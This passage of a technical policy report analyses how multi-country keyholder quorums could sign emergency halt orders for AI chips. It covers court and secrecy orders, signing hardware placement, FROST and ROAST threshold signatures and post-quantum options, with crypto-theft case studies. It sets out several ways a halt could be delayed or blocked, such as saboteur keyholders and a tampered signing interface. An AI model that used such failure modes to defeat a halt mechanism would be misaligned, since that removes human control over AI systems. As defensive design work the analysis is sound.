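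Limits within one group also do not prevent a keyholder from belonging to several. The Arbitrum Foundation reports that Gauntlet, a firm on its security council, also serves on the councils of two other blockchain networks, Scroll and Polygon. One court order against Gauntlet could affect all three councils at once. Petrie's proposal to use separate keys for separate batches of chips would have the same weakness if the same institutions held keys for every batch.

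### Courts, borders and instructions

A court can become involved soon after a freeze. Nine days after the Arbitrum council froze stolen ether in April 2026, lawyers for victims of North Korea issued a restraining notice. Their clients hold unpaid US judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and they argue that the ether is North Korean state property because a hacking group controlled by that state stole it, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit From Arbitrum*. The notice, posted in the forum discussion *Constitutional AIP*, forbade any sale, transfer or "interference with" such property and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court.

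A federal court in New York let the lawyers serve the notice without a conventional company to receive it. They could post it on Arbitrum's forum and mail copies to the legal entities behind the organisation, large holders of its currency and the members of the security council, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*. Individual keyholders can thus receive legal papers about a decision they made as a group.

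The notice came too late to affect the freeze, but it threatened the release of the money, which was then going to a vote. Court orders would probably also interfere more with restarting chips than with halting them, since few owners could obtain an order within two hours but many could within nine days. If restarting the chips takes five of seven signatures, an order that binds three keyholders could keep them idle, including chips that everyone agreed were safe. With two keys per country, a court in one country could not do this alone.

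A court order could delay the halt itself if a chip owner obtained it beforehand. The owner might sue as soon as the scheme began and ask a judge to forbid keyholders in the same country to sign any order against its chips. The Arbitrum notice also covered property that came into the organisation's possession later, so an order can apply to future events. Optimism's charter lets members take any action they believe necessary to comply with the law. A chip keyholder with the same freedom could obey the judge by refusing to sign, without breaking the quorum's rules.

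A secrecy order, which forbids its recipient to reveal that the order exists, would do more damage than an open one. The organisers can replace two keyholders who announce that they cannot sign, but if the two keep quiet, the other five go into the next emergency without knowing that all of them must sign. If each is 90% likely to sign, all five do so 59% of the time. Optimism's council requires members to prove periodically that they still have access to their keys, but a keyholder under a secrecy order would pass that test. Keyholders could instead state every week that no authority had given them instructions, so that a missing statement would be a warning. Whether they could lawfully stop making the statement would depend on the country.

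Border closures can affect many keyholders at once, as happened to the representatives who help guard the root key in 2020. They normally travel to one of two sites in the United States for a ceremony every three months, and ICANN planned the next one for 23 April in Virginia. On 31 March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, that some representatives had withdrawn because of government or company restrictions and that others could not get flights. IANA was no longer highly confident of reaching the quorum. Moonesamy (2020), a representative who had agreed to attend a later ceremony, replied that the country where he lived had suspended flights abroad.

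The three representatives in the United States could in principle have replaced the international group, but one was unavailable on the planned date. ICANN noted that a ceremony with only those three would have had no safety margin. It instead moved the ceremony to California, where staff acted as surrogates for four representatives who had sent in the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The ceremony took place on the original date. Staff signed enough material for three quarters instead of one so that nobody would need to travel for the rest of the year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020).

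ICANN had about three months to work around the restrictions. A chip quorum with a two-hour deadline could not wait for anyone to cross a border even in normal times, so each keyholder needs a way to sign from their own country. Travel bans would then not delay a halt unless a keyholder was abroad without a signing device when the borders closed.

States may also instruct their keyholders directly. If the keyholders are regulators, this is by design, since regulators sign on behalf of their governments. Petrie and colleagues would accept this in their plan for international control of chip rules, where changes would need signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of participating states. They argue that requiring the approval of several major states would make it hard for any one of them to use the rules for its own political ends.

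A government may find it harder to instruct an independent university or laboratory, but their independence varies by country. A government that funds a laboratory or licenses its work can make its wishes known without giving instructions. In an emergency, a keyholder unsure of the government's position will probably ask, and the ministry may take hours to reply. A clear rule that the keyholder may decide alone would save that time, if the keyholder could trust the government to respect it.

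### Whether more countries mean more delay

Adding countries brings in more lawyers, ministries and governments with their own interests. Belfield compares multiparty control of chips to "distributing a veto". In his arrangement, a frontier training run begins only after every party has approved it, so a veto errs on the side of caution. A veto over a halt order would leave the chips running, so the argument for giving many states a say over new training runs does not carry over to emergency halts.

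The delay this causes depends on how often each country's review runs past the deadline. Suppose a late review stops every keyholder in its country from signing in time, reviews in different countries are independent, and each keyholder in a country whose review finishes on time has a 90% chance of signing. The table gives the success rate of a 5-of-7 quorum during waking hours.

| Chance that a country's review is too slow | Seven keys in one country | Four countries (2, 2, 2 and 1 keys) | Seven countries |
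|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 50.7% | 48.7% |

When reviews are usually quick, spreading the keys over seven countries barely raises the chance of failure, because the quorum can spare two keys. When 30% of reviews are slow, the objection is strong, because the seven-country group fails more than half the time. At the two lower rates, four countries, the minimum under the cap, do worse than seven, because one slow review in a country with two keys removes both of the keys the quorum can spare.

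The single-country column looks good partly because it leaves out the risk of one government forcing or refusing a halt alone, which is the reason for having a quorum. At 30%, that government's own slow review would account for nearly all the failures. A government might also refuse a halt to protect its own company's chips, and that refusal would not be random.

A lower threshold makes it more practical to include more countries. With seven countries and a 30% chance of slow review in each, lowering the quorum from five to four raises the success rate from 48.7% to 76.6%. Blocking a halt would then take four countries instead of three, and ordering one would take four instead of five.

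Much of the legal work could also happen before any emergency. Lawyers in each country could settle whether the keyholder may sign without asking a minister, which courts could intervene and who would pay if a halt proved mistaken. The proposal to release Arbitrum's frozen ether included an indemnity for security council members, according to The Cryptonomist (2026), but by then the members had already taken the risk. If similar protection, agreed in advance, cut the chance of a slow review from 30% to 5%, a seven-country group that needs five signatures would succeed nearly twice as often.

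## Signing hardware placed in advance

Engineers can set up signing equipment long before an emergency, just as lawyers can settle a keyholder's right to sign. In the two-hour example, the fifth keyholder spent 30 minutes getting to a signing device, longer than on any other stage, and three minutes using it. The time needed to reach the device depends mainly on where the keyholder's institution keeps it.

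### What has to be ready

To sign within minutes of deciding, a keyholder needs an HSM within reach that already holds the key or key share, the card or PIN that unlocks it, electricity, a recently tested network link, and software that recognises the format of a halt order. These are easy to arrange in advance but can be slow to fix at night. If each of the five works 98% of the time, independently of the others, and a keyholder who has all of them has a 90% chance of signing within two hours, the keyholder's overall chance is 81%. The chance of reaching a 5-of-7 quorum in that time then falls from 97.4% to about 87%.

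Petrie would hardwire the public keys into the circuit, so the keyholders have to generate their keys before the factory makes the first chip. They can do this jointly, so that nobody ever has the complete private key, or a trusted dealer can create the key and hand out the shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method of threshold signing and describes the dealer as one option. The keyholders must trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them afterwards, because a dealer who kept a copy of the key could halt every chip alone.

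The network link has to deliver messages reliably and let each party check who sent them. Connolly and colleagues do not require the messages to be secret, because reading them does not help an eavesdropper forge a signature. A chip quorum would still encrypt the link so that operators get no warning of a halt.

They also recommend that signers check their input instead of signing whatever arrives. An HSM that accepts only well-formed halt orders would be less useful to a hacker who controls the keyholder's computer, although it would still accept a false halt order in the right format.

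### Where to keep the device

In the example, the stages that don't involve the signing device take 77 minutes, which leaves 43 minutes of the two hours to reach the device, unlock it and sign. The table compares four places to keep the device, with the office case split by where the keyholder is. The times are assumptions.

| Placement | Reach, unlock and sign | Total from alert | What a thief needs |
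|---|---|---|---|
| Carried by the keyholder | 8 min | 85 min | The device and its PIN |
| Staffed office, keyholder in the building | 13 min | 90 min | Entry to the office, and a card or PIN |
| Staffed office, keyholder at home | 48 min | 125 min | The same |
| Vault that three people must open | 70 min | 147 min | Three people's credentials and entry to the vault |
| Online HSM approved remotely | 5 min | 82 min | Control of the approval channel, or a flaw in the HSM |

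Signers can use a carried device at night and abroad. It is also the easiest to steal, and a criminal can threaten the person carrying it. But a thief would have to get devices and PINs from five people in several countries before anyone noticed. If each carried device had an independent 5% chance a year of being obtained by a thief along with its PIN, the chance of a thief getting five of seven in a given year would be about 1 in 166,000. Remote attacks on carried devices are more worrying, because one method can work on several signers, as it did against Radiant Capital's hardware wallets in 2024.

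A signing device kept in an office is quick to reach only while someone with authority is there. In the table, a keyholder who travels from home misses the deadline by five minutes, or beats it by 20 if they read the evidence on the way. Staffing the office overnight would remove the journey but give more people access to the device.

The root key of the internet's domain name system is a documented example of vault storage. Its signing ceremonies need several people in one place, which is practical because they happen only every three months. In an emergency, nobody can open the vault until the last required person arrives. If three specific people were required and their travel times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 minutes, the last would arrive after 55 minutes on average. Seven keyholders with a vault each would also need at least 21 people on call. Vaults are better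 suited to the encrypted backups that Petrie recommends, or to keys that only restart chips, since a restart can usually wait a day.

An online HSM is always connected and signs when its owner remotely approves a request. IPTF, which publishes designs for institutions on the Ethereum project's website, gives the example of a bank that requires approval from two of three departments to transfer digital assets. The operations desk submits a transfer, software checks it against the bank's limits and list of permitted recipients, and a compliance officer approves it on a dashboard. Two signing machines then produce the signature. A chip keyholder could approve a halt in the same way while traveling.

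The weakness is the software that checks requests between the person and the HSM. IPTF warns that this software, if compromised, can release signatures that break the owner's rules, and suggests adding offline approvals for high-value transactions. If all seven keyholders bought the same online service and there were a 1% chance a year that someone found a way to make it sign, the risk of an unauthorized halt would be about 1,700 times that of the carried devices above. The keyholders should therefore not all use the same service.

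A keyholder could also keep the HSM in a guarded office, connected to the network, and carry a small device for approving requests. The HSM would sign only after the device approved the request. This would be about as fast as the online HSM. A thief who took the device would not have the key, and the institution could cancel the device and issue another.

### Three ways to combine the approvals

The chip can count separate signatures, one HSM can hold a single key and use it only after *m* operators log in, or the keyholders can compute a threshold signature. These options fail in different ways.

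| | Separate signatures | One HSM, *m* logins | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in the chip | All *n* public keys and the rule | One public key | One public key |
| Location of the complete private key | There is none | In the HSM and its backups | Nowhere |
| Enforcer of the threshold | The chip | The HSM | The mathematics of the shares |
| One approver drops out | Another signature counts instead | Another operator logs in | The group may have to start again |
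| Replacing a keyholder | Hand over the device, or make new chips | Issue a new card | Compute new shares |

Separate signatures are the simplest option for the keyholders. Each one signs without waiting for the others, and the order becomes valid with the fifth signature. The chip needs a little more circuitry. Seven 64-byte public keys take up about 3,600 bits of fixed memory, and one verification circuit can check the signatures one after another. The order is also longer, which hardly matters for a halt but raises fees for Bitcoin users. *ROAST* describes a network whose 11-of-15 wallet must publish all 15 public keys and 11 signatures with each payment, at high cost in fees.

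An HSM with several logins is convenient when the operators work in the same building. A chip quorum would have its keyholders in several countries, and the HSM can be in only one. The government there could seize it and block every halt. Copies in other countries would prevent this, but each copy would contain the whole key. A flaw in the HSM's login check could also let an attacker bypass the quorum. At the 1% annual chance assumed above, that flaw would be far more likely than five separate thefts.

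Chip circuits that use symmetric encryption may need this method anyway. Petrie suggests including some of these circuits, in which the chip and the authorizer share the same secret key. Because there is no public key to check a threshold signature against, the authorizer must either keep the secret in one well-guarded HSM or use more elaborate joint computation.

A threshold signature avoids both the long key list and the single HSM, but its signers depend on each other while they sign.

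### How FROST makes one signature

FROST, the method that Connolly and colleagues specify, starts by splitting the private key *s* into shares. The dealer or the keyholders choose a random polynomial *f* of degree *m* − 1 with *f*(0) = *s*, and keyholder *i* receives the share sᵢ = *f*(*i*). In a small 2-of-3 example, let *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The private key is 7 and the shares are 10, 13 and 16. Keyholders 1 and 3 together have enough to work out the key, because

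1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 7

The weights 1.5 and −0.5 depend only on which keyholders take part. FROST calls such a weight λᵢ. In a 5-of-7 quorum the polynomial has degree four, so five shares determine it and four reveal nothing about the key. Real keys are about 250 bits long, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number.

Signers in FROST never compute this sum directly, because anyone who did would learn the key. Instead, each signer uses their weighted share to compute part of a signature, and the parts add up to the full signature. The calculation uses *G*, a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical. The group's public key is *Y* = *s* · *G*.

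In the first round, each signer picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ. Cryptographers call these nonces too, but unlike the nonce a chip sends to its authorizer, they must stay secret. The signer publishes only the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢ · *G* and Eᵢ = eᵢ · *G*.

In the second round, a coordinator sends each chosen signer the halt order *M* and the list *L* of everybody's commitments. The signer uses a hash function *H*, which turns any input into an unpredictable number of fixed size, to calculate

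ρᵢ = *H*(*Y*, *M*, *L*, *i*)

*R* = Σ (Dᵢ + ρᵢ · Eᵢ)

*c* = *H*(*R*, *Y*, *M*)

The sum runs over the chosen signers. Each then sends back a signature share:

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢ*c*

The coordinator adds the shares to get *z*, and the signature is the pair (*R*, *z*). The weighted key shares add up to *s*, so *z* equals the sum of the nonce terms plus *cs*. The chip recalculates *c* and checks that

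*z* · *G* = *R* + *c* · *Y*

That is the same check it would make for a single signer.

The factor ρᵢ ties each share to one order and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the results into a signature on a message that nobody approved. Komlo and Goldberg designed the factor in *FROST* to prevent this attack, which works against several earlier schemes. The coordinator learns no secrets, so a corrupt coordinator can spoil a signing session but can't forge an order.

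FROST produces Schnorr signatures, but Petrie's main block checks ECDSA signatures, another common type. A chip with only ECDSA circuits would reject a FROST signature, so the designers have to choose between the two types before manufacture. Threshold methods for ECDSA exist but have generally needed more messages than FROST. Komlo and Goldberg cite one with eight rounds, although newer work has reduced the number to two.

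### Preparing the first round

The nonces don't depend on the message, so keyholders can produce them in batches months before an emergency and leave the commitments with the coordinator. In Komlo and Goldberg's version, each signer then receives one request and sends one reply. Connolly and colleagues leave this single-round version out of their specification, but *Thetacrypt* (2025), a software service for threshold cryptography, supports it.

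This matters more for people than for computers. In the earlier example, the five fastest keyholders are ready between 20 and 70 minutes after the request. If they had to do both rounds during the emergency, the second could not start until the fifth keyholder had finished the first. The other four would have to leave their devices connected or come back to them, and anyone who boarded a plane after the first round would delay the whole group.

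Stored nonces need as much protection as the key. An attacker who sees three signature shares made with the same pair of nonces usually has three equations in three unknowns, the nonces dᵢ and eᵢ and the keyholder's share sᵢ, and can solve for the share. The HSM must delete each pair after use, and nobody should restore it from a backup that still contains used pairs.

### When a chosen signer drops out

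The commitment list *L* fixes which keyholders sign. If one of the five chosen keyholders doesn't reply, the other four shares can't be combined with anyone else's, and the coordinator has to start again with a new group. Suppose the coordinator picks five of the seven keyholders before knowing who is available, and each has an 80% chance of signing within two hours. The chance that all five sign in that time is 33%, compared with an 85% chance that at least five of the seven would.

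A single saboteur can therefore stall a signing attempt, even though it takes three keyholders to block a 5-of-7 halt. If a signer sends a faulty share, the coordinator can detect it using that keyholder's public information and exclude the sender. Silence is harder to handle because the coordinator can't tell a slow signer from one who will never answer. If the coordinator waited ten minutes for each silent signer, two saboteurs could delay the halt by 20 minutes before the five honest keyholders signed together.

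Ruffing and colleagues developed ROAST to solve this problem. The coordinator keeps a list of responsive signers. Whenever the list reaches *m* names, the coordinator takes those signers off it and starts a session with them. Signers who complete their part return to the list and can join another session while earlier ones stay open. A signer who stalls stays off the list and so holds up only one session. In a 5-of-7 quorum, two disruptive signers can hold up at most two sessions, so a third would consist of the five honest signers.

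Ruffing and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary council in which seven of 13 members must sign a bill. They also consider preparing a separate copy of the bill for every possible group of seven. That method never gets stuck, but they reject it because it needs 1,716 copies.

A 5-of-7 quorum has only 21 possible groups of signers, and each keyholder belongs to 15 of them. With nonces stored in advance, a keyholder's device could produce a signature share for each of those 15 groups after one approval. Once the fifth keyholder approved, the five would have a complete signature, and nobody would have to approve again. ROAST can also avoid repeat approvals if each keyholder approves the order once and their HSM then joins as many signing sessions as the order needs.

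Both methods need a working coordinator, so several institutions should be able to fill that role. *ROAST in Rust* (Schacher, 2024) reports tests in which the role rotated among the signing machines.

### Measured signing times

Schacher timed FROST and ROAST on seven rented single-core servers with a threshold of five. The servers were either all in Frankfurt or spread around the world.

| Method, 5-of-7 | Median, one region | Median, worldwide | 95% finished within, worldwide |
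|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 39 ms | 219 ms | 247 ms |
| ROAST, everyone honest | 61 ms | 339 ms | 545 ms |
| ROAST, two disruptive signers | 95 ms | 784 ms | 911 ms |

Even the slowest median is about 0.01% of two hours. Most of that time is spent sending messages. *Multilayer Environment and Toolchain for Holistic NetwOrk Design and Analysis* (2023) reports that computing a 2-of-3 FROST signature took about half a millisecond on one machine with no network.

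The worldwide results for seven servers were slower, relative to larger groups, than Schacher expected, and the simulated saboteurs did not coordinate. In the ROAST developers' worst case, with 100 signers and a threshold of 67, signing averaged 6.4 seconds. All of these tests used ordinary computers, and a small HSM or smart card could take longer. Even if such a device made the worldwide FROST median a hundred times slower, the signature would take only 22 seconds.

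When keyholders take 20 to 70 minutes to respond, a faster signing algorithm would barely speed up an emergency halt. Keeping the signing device closer to them or giving them a louder pager would save far more time.

Computing speed matters for expiring licences. Schacher's seven servers completed every request at 50 ROAST signatures a second when all seven were honest, but no method tested could keep up with 75 a second. Signing 23,000 individual licences a second would need batch signing or far more machines.

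### Replacing keyholders without replacing chips

Petrie prefers hardwired public keys to keys that the manufacturer writes into the chip afterwards, because nobody can change hardwired keys by accident or on purpose. The drawback is that the chip accepts the same keys for its whole life, even when keyholders resign, lose their devices or fall under suspicion.

If the chip counts separate signatures, it always requires five from the same seven keys. If one keyholder a year withdrew and nobody took over its key, only four would remain after three years, too few to halt the oldest chips. If those chips ran on expiring licences, they would stop permanently, because four keyholders couldn't renew the licences. A departing keyholder could hand its HSM to a successor, since the device doesn't reveal the key, but the successor would have to trust that no backup of the key remained.

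The designers could instead hardwire keys used only to approve a list of current keyholders. Chips would then need to store the newest list. Otherwise, someone could restart a chip and give it an old list that included a dismissed keyholder. Petrie's main block loses all its data when the power goes off, so this would require some permanent memory.

Threshold signatures make replacement easier because, as IPTF describes, key shares can be refreshed while the public key stays the same. In the 2-of-3 example, the keyholders could add 2*x* to the polynomial, giving *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* and new shares of 12, 17 and 22. The key is still 7, but an old share no longer works with a new one. Combining keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 3's new share would give 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 22 = 4 instead of 7. A similar procedure can give a share to a new institution, or change a 5-of-7 quorum into a 5-of-9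 one, without changing the chips.

Refreshing the shares also gives a thief less time to steal enough of them. If each of seven shares has a 2% chance of being stolen each year and nobody refreshes them, the chance that a thief has at least five after five years is about 1 in 6,900. With yearly refreshes, the thief must steal five within the same year, and the chance of that happening during the five years falls to about 1 in 3 million. The keyholders have to delete their old shares at each refresh, because any five old shares would still produce valid orders. They also have to replace lost shares promptly, since a group that has lost three of seven can no longer refresh or sign.

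This flexibility makes the threshold harder for governments to verify. A government that inspects a chip with seven hardwired keys can see that a halt takes five signatures. A chip with one public key would look the same even if the keyholders had changed the threshold to two. Governments would have to observe each refresh or trust the group that carries it out.

Petrie suggests using separate keys for each batch of chips as protection against theft. Separate keys also limit how long a bad choice of rule or algorithm lasts, because newer batches can use a different one. However, an order to stop every chip then needs a signature for each batch. This takes hardly any extra time if the same keyholders serve all the batches and approve the signatures together. If two batches have separate 5-of-7 quorums, each with an independent 85.2% chance of signing within two hours, the chance that both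 sign in that time is only 72.6%.

### Quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from an ECDSA or Schnorr public key, and FROST doesn't protect against this. IPTF rates the risk for long-lived custody keys as high and advises institutions to plan a move to newer algorithms. Chips with hardwired keys can't switch algorithms later, so Petrie would include some quantum-resistant blocks from the start.

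The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024. One signer can use it easily, but splitting the signing among a group is difficult. ML-DSA generates candidate signatures and discards any that could reveal something about the key if published, until one passes. A group has to check each candidate together without revealing the secrets the check depends on.

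*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) compares methods that produce signatures an ordinary ML-DSA verifier accepts. Two support thresholds only up to six, with one taking three rounds of messages and the other six. A third works for any threshold but takes 16 to 29 rounds, and another serves only two parties. Kao's own design took between 5.8 and 22 milliseconds for a 3-of-5 signature, depending on the version. In one version, meant for human approval, signers prepare their nonces beforehand and respond within a period such as five minutes. A chip quorum would need a longer period, because the responses of the five fastest keyholders in the example are spread over 50 minutes.

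The number of rounds matters little once every device is connected. *Thetacrypt* measured an average round trip of about 100 milliseconds between servers on three continents. If each round took that long, 29 rounds would take about three seconds. But all the devices must stay connected until the last keyholder approves, which rules out devices that keyholders unplug after signing.

Security is the larger problem. Two months later, *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presented a new design and discussed other researchers' attacks. Kao and Chang proved that if the signers' nonces add up to a sum that the signature exposes, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion signatures. Their design works this way, and they require a new public key after about 16,000 signatures. It needs one round if the signers trust a secure processor and two rounds without one. The two-round version needs at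 least 2*m* − 1 keyholders for a threshold of *m*, so a threshold of five would require nine keyholders instead of seven.

A chip with a hardwired public key can't accept a new one, so this signature limit would apply for the chip's whole life. The limit would not affect halt orders, since a quorum would sign only a handful in emergencies and drills. Keyholders who signed one batch of licences every 12 hours would produce 3,650 signatures in five years, which is also within the limit. With hourly batches, they would reach it in less than two years.

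The chip could instead count separate ML-DSA signatures, which avoids threshold cryptography. Five signatures of 3.3 kilobytes each make an order of about 17 kilobytes, small enough to send easily. The seven public keys would total about 14 kilobytes, too much to repeat in thousands of blocks, but each block could store a 32-byte fingerprint of the list and receive the keys with the order. A careful design would require both conventional and ML-DSA signatures on every halt order, so that an attacker would have to break both methods to forge an order. A keyholder's device could produce both signatures after a single approval.

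## What keyholders check and decide before they sign

Once five keyholders have approved an order, their devices can produce the signature in under a second. The slow part is what people do before they approve. In the two-hour example, the fifth keyholder spent 50 minutes confirming the requester's identity, reading the evidence and deciding, and three minutes checking the order and signing it. These times are invented, but a theft in April 2026 provides real ones, because three groups with very different decisions to make took emergency action in response.

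### The KelpDAO theft and the first freezes

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its owners have committed to helping run Ethereum. Owners can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge, a program that locks tokens on one chain while matching tokens circulate on another. Before the bridge released locked tokens on Ethereum, a single verifier run by the company LayerZero had to confirm that someone had given up the matching tokens on another chain. The verifier checked this by querying several servers.

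According to *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), a dashboard of blockchain records, the attackers replaced the software on two of those servers and flooded the others with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier then confirmed a transfer that had never happened. At 17:35:35 UTC on Saturday 18 April, the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $293 million, to the attackers.

The attackers deposited most of the rsETH with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed 52,440 ether against it within about eight minutes of the theft. No group of people could have read the evidence and signed an order in that time.

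Kelp's own keyholders blocked the attackers' address at 18:23:11, nearly 48 minutes after the theft. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) puts the pause of Kelp's core programs slightly earlier, at about 46 minutes. The attackers tried to collect another 40,000 rsETH at 18:26:35 and failed because Kelp had blocked their address three minutes and 24 seconds earlier. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) values the tokens this saved at about $95 million. Rekt's *KelpDao* fairly criticizes the pause for coming only after the vault was empty, but it overlooks the second attempt.

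The 48 minutes include the time it took to notice the theft, so Kelp's keyholders took less than that to sign. Their decision was easy because the tokens were Kelp's own product, the function that blocked the address already existed, and the group could undo a mistaken block.

Aave's Guardian, which holds emergency powers over the lending service, began freezing its rsETH markets at 18:52, about 76 minutes after the theft, according to Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026). Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) records that the Guardian froze six markets for wrapped ether (a form of ether that programs can trade like any other token) at about 02:00 on 20 April, more than 32 hours after the theft.

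The Guardian already had the power to freeze both tokens, but the second freeze was harder to justify because nobody had compromised wrapped ether and most of its depositors had nothing to do with Kelp. The danger to the wrapped ether markets also took time to develop, and Aave first tried changing interest rates, so hesitation explains only part of the delay.

### The Arbitrum freeze

The attackers left 30,766 of the borrowed ether, worth about $71 million, in one account on Arbitrum. Griff Green, a member of Arbitrum's security council, told Guzman (2026), in *Inside Arbitrum’s Decision to Take Back Stolen $72M From North Korea*, that a freeze was possible because the thief had left the money in one place for so long, which he said was very rare.

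The council had no ready-made way to freeze one account. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that built Arbitrum, recalled that "the default was do nothing" until a member suggested a way to freeze the money without affecting anyone else (TradeBytes (2026) quotes his interview with CoinDesk). Somebody then had to write the transaction. Its three steps were:

1. Replace the program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum with a version containing one extra function.
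2. Use that function to send a message that appeared to come from the thief's account, moving the ether to an address the thief did not control.
3. Restore the original program.

The council bundled the steps so that all of them would take effect or none would. According to Arbitrum's notice, contributors to the project prepared the transaction and the council verified it before signing. This was much harder than confirming that an order says "pause", because members had to satisfy themselves that unfamiliar code would move one account's money and make no other lasting change. BlockSec points out that the same method could move any asset held by any address on Arbitrum.

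Law enforcement supplied information about the identity of the thief, whom investigators had linked to North Korea. The council then had to decide whether to act at all. Green described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" in a post that Bitcoinist (2026) reproduces. Nine of the 12 members voted in favour. The rules require only nine signatures, so the other three may have been asleep or not needed, although Bitcoinist takes the vote as a sign of how divided the council was.

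Arbitrum's notice puts the freeze at 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on 20 April. The earlier date must be right, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on 21 April and described the freeze as complete. The notice seems to combine a UTC date with an Eastern time. Blockchain records show the ether moving at 03:35:08 UTC on 21 April, or 11:35 pm Eastern Time on 20 April. The nine minutes between the reported freeze and this transfer are probably the time the message took to pass from Ethereum to Arbitrum.

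The freeze therefore came 58 hours after the theft. The table compares it with the other actions. All four times include detection.

| Action | Method ready in advance? | Main difficulty | Time after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp blocks the attackers' address | Yes | Noticing the theft | 48 min |
| Aave freezes rsETH | Yes | Noticing the theft | 76 min |
| Aave freezes wrapped ether | Yes | Harm to uninvolved users | 32 h |
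| Arbitrum freezes the stolen ether | No | Whether to act, and how | 58 h |

Nobody has published the time at which the Arbitrum council was first asked to act, so 58 hours is an upper limit on how long it took to sign. Someone who replied to the notice asked for a full timeline for this reason. Collecting nine signatures does not take days, since the same council completed an emergency upgrade in October 2025 within two hours and seven minutes of the request. If the signatures took that long in April too, they account for less than 4% of the 58 hours. The rest was spent tracing the money, identifying the thief, debating, and writing and checking the transaction, in unknown proportions.

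The delay did no harm to the Arbitrum freeze because the attackers waited. BlockSec found that they began scattering about 25,000 ether held on Ethereum at 08:05 UTC on 21 April, four and a half hours after the freeze. If they had done the same on Arbitrum over the weekend, the council would have had nothing left to freeze when it finished its debate. The timing also suggests that a partial freeze warns its target. Keyholders who halt one of several data centres running a dangerous system could alert whoever controls the others, which is a reason to name all the known sites in one order.

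Keyholders with a fixed halt order for AI chips would not have to write code in an emergency, so their technical task would resemble Kelp's. But they would be halting chips that belong to other people, so their decision would be closer to Arbitrum's.

### What a keyholder has to establish

A keyholder has to know that the request is genuine. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service, after spending months earning trust. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes how they posed as a trading firm, met Drift contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own. The keys worked as intended, but the thieves misled Drift's security council into giving them what the law firm calls a pre-signed "blank cheque", then took the money in twelve minutes.

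*Emergency Procedures*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, recommends code words agreed in advance, confirmation through more than one channel, and video calls for critical decisions. If somebody takes over a member's messaging account, the others should distrust all recent messages from it and cancel any pending orders that came through it. A chip keyholder could also phone the requester back on a number from the keyholder's own records, which takes a few minutes and does not depend on anything in the request.

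Drift is another reason to limit how long an approval lasts, since an approval that never expires can be used when nobody expects it. A chip without a clock can't reject an old halt order by its date, and it can reject one by serial number only if the quorum has since issued a higher number.

An authentic request can still be a false alarm. Suppose a real emergency occurs once in ten years, while honest monitoring staff send ten mistaken requests a year. About one request in 101 is real. If keyholders apply a check that every real emergency passes and 95% of false alarms fail, one in six of the remaining requests is real. A second, equally accurate check based on independent evidence raises that to four in five.

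The second check helps only if its evidence is separate. In the Kelp theft, the verifier's key was safe and its signature was valid, but the information it signed was false. The tampered servers gave the forged record only to the verifier and gave everyone else the true one. Anyone who had looked at the other blockchain by another route would have seen that no tokens had been given up. Seven keyholders who all read the same dashboard could be deceived in the same way. Some of them should get their information from the cloud provider, the victim or their own analysts.

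Keyholders must also judge whether the halt is proportionate. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *K* the cost of the halt, signing is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *K*

At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping a million chips for six hours costs $12 million in lost computing. If a halt would prevent $300 million of harm, about as much as the Kelp theft, keyholders should sign when *p* is above 4%. The unchecked request above, with a probability of about 1%, would qualify only after one check. If the order stopped only 10,000 chips, the cost would be $120,000, and even the unchecked request would qualify. Keyholders can therefore sign a narrower order sooner, because they need less evidence.

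This calculation leaves out anyone who depends on the halted chips, such as a hospital, whose losses are hard to price. It also assumes that the order names the right chips. Travers Smith warns that investigators might mistakenly trace stolen money to an innocent person's account, and that the owner might then have a claim against whoever froze it. The operator of a data centre halted in error could make a similar complaint.

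Some of the harm is political. Critics of the Arbitrum freeze asked what would stop the authorities from compelling the council to take money back whenever it suited them, according to DL News' *Arbitrum takes back $71m from Kelp DAO hacker*. The first chip halt would set a similar precedent. Keyholders will want to discuss it, and they could do most of that before an emergency.

### What the device signs

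The keyholder's last check is that the order the device is about to sign matches the one on the screen. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page where its signers reviewed transactions. The page showed the routine transfer the signers expected, while their signing devices received an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers stole no keys, and several people approved the instruction, but they all relied on the same page.

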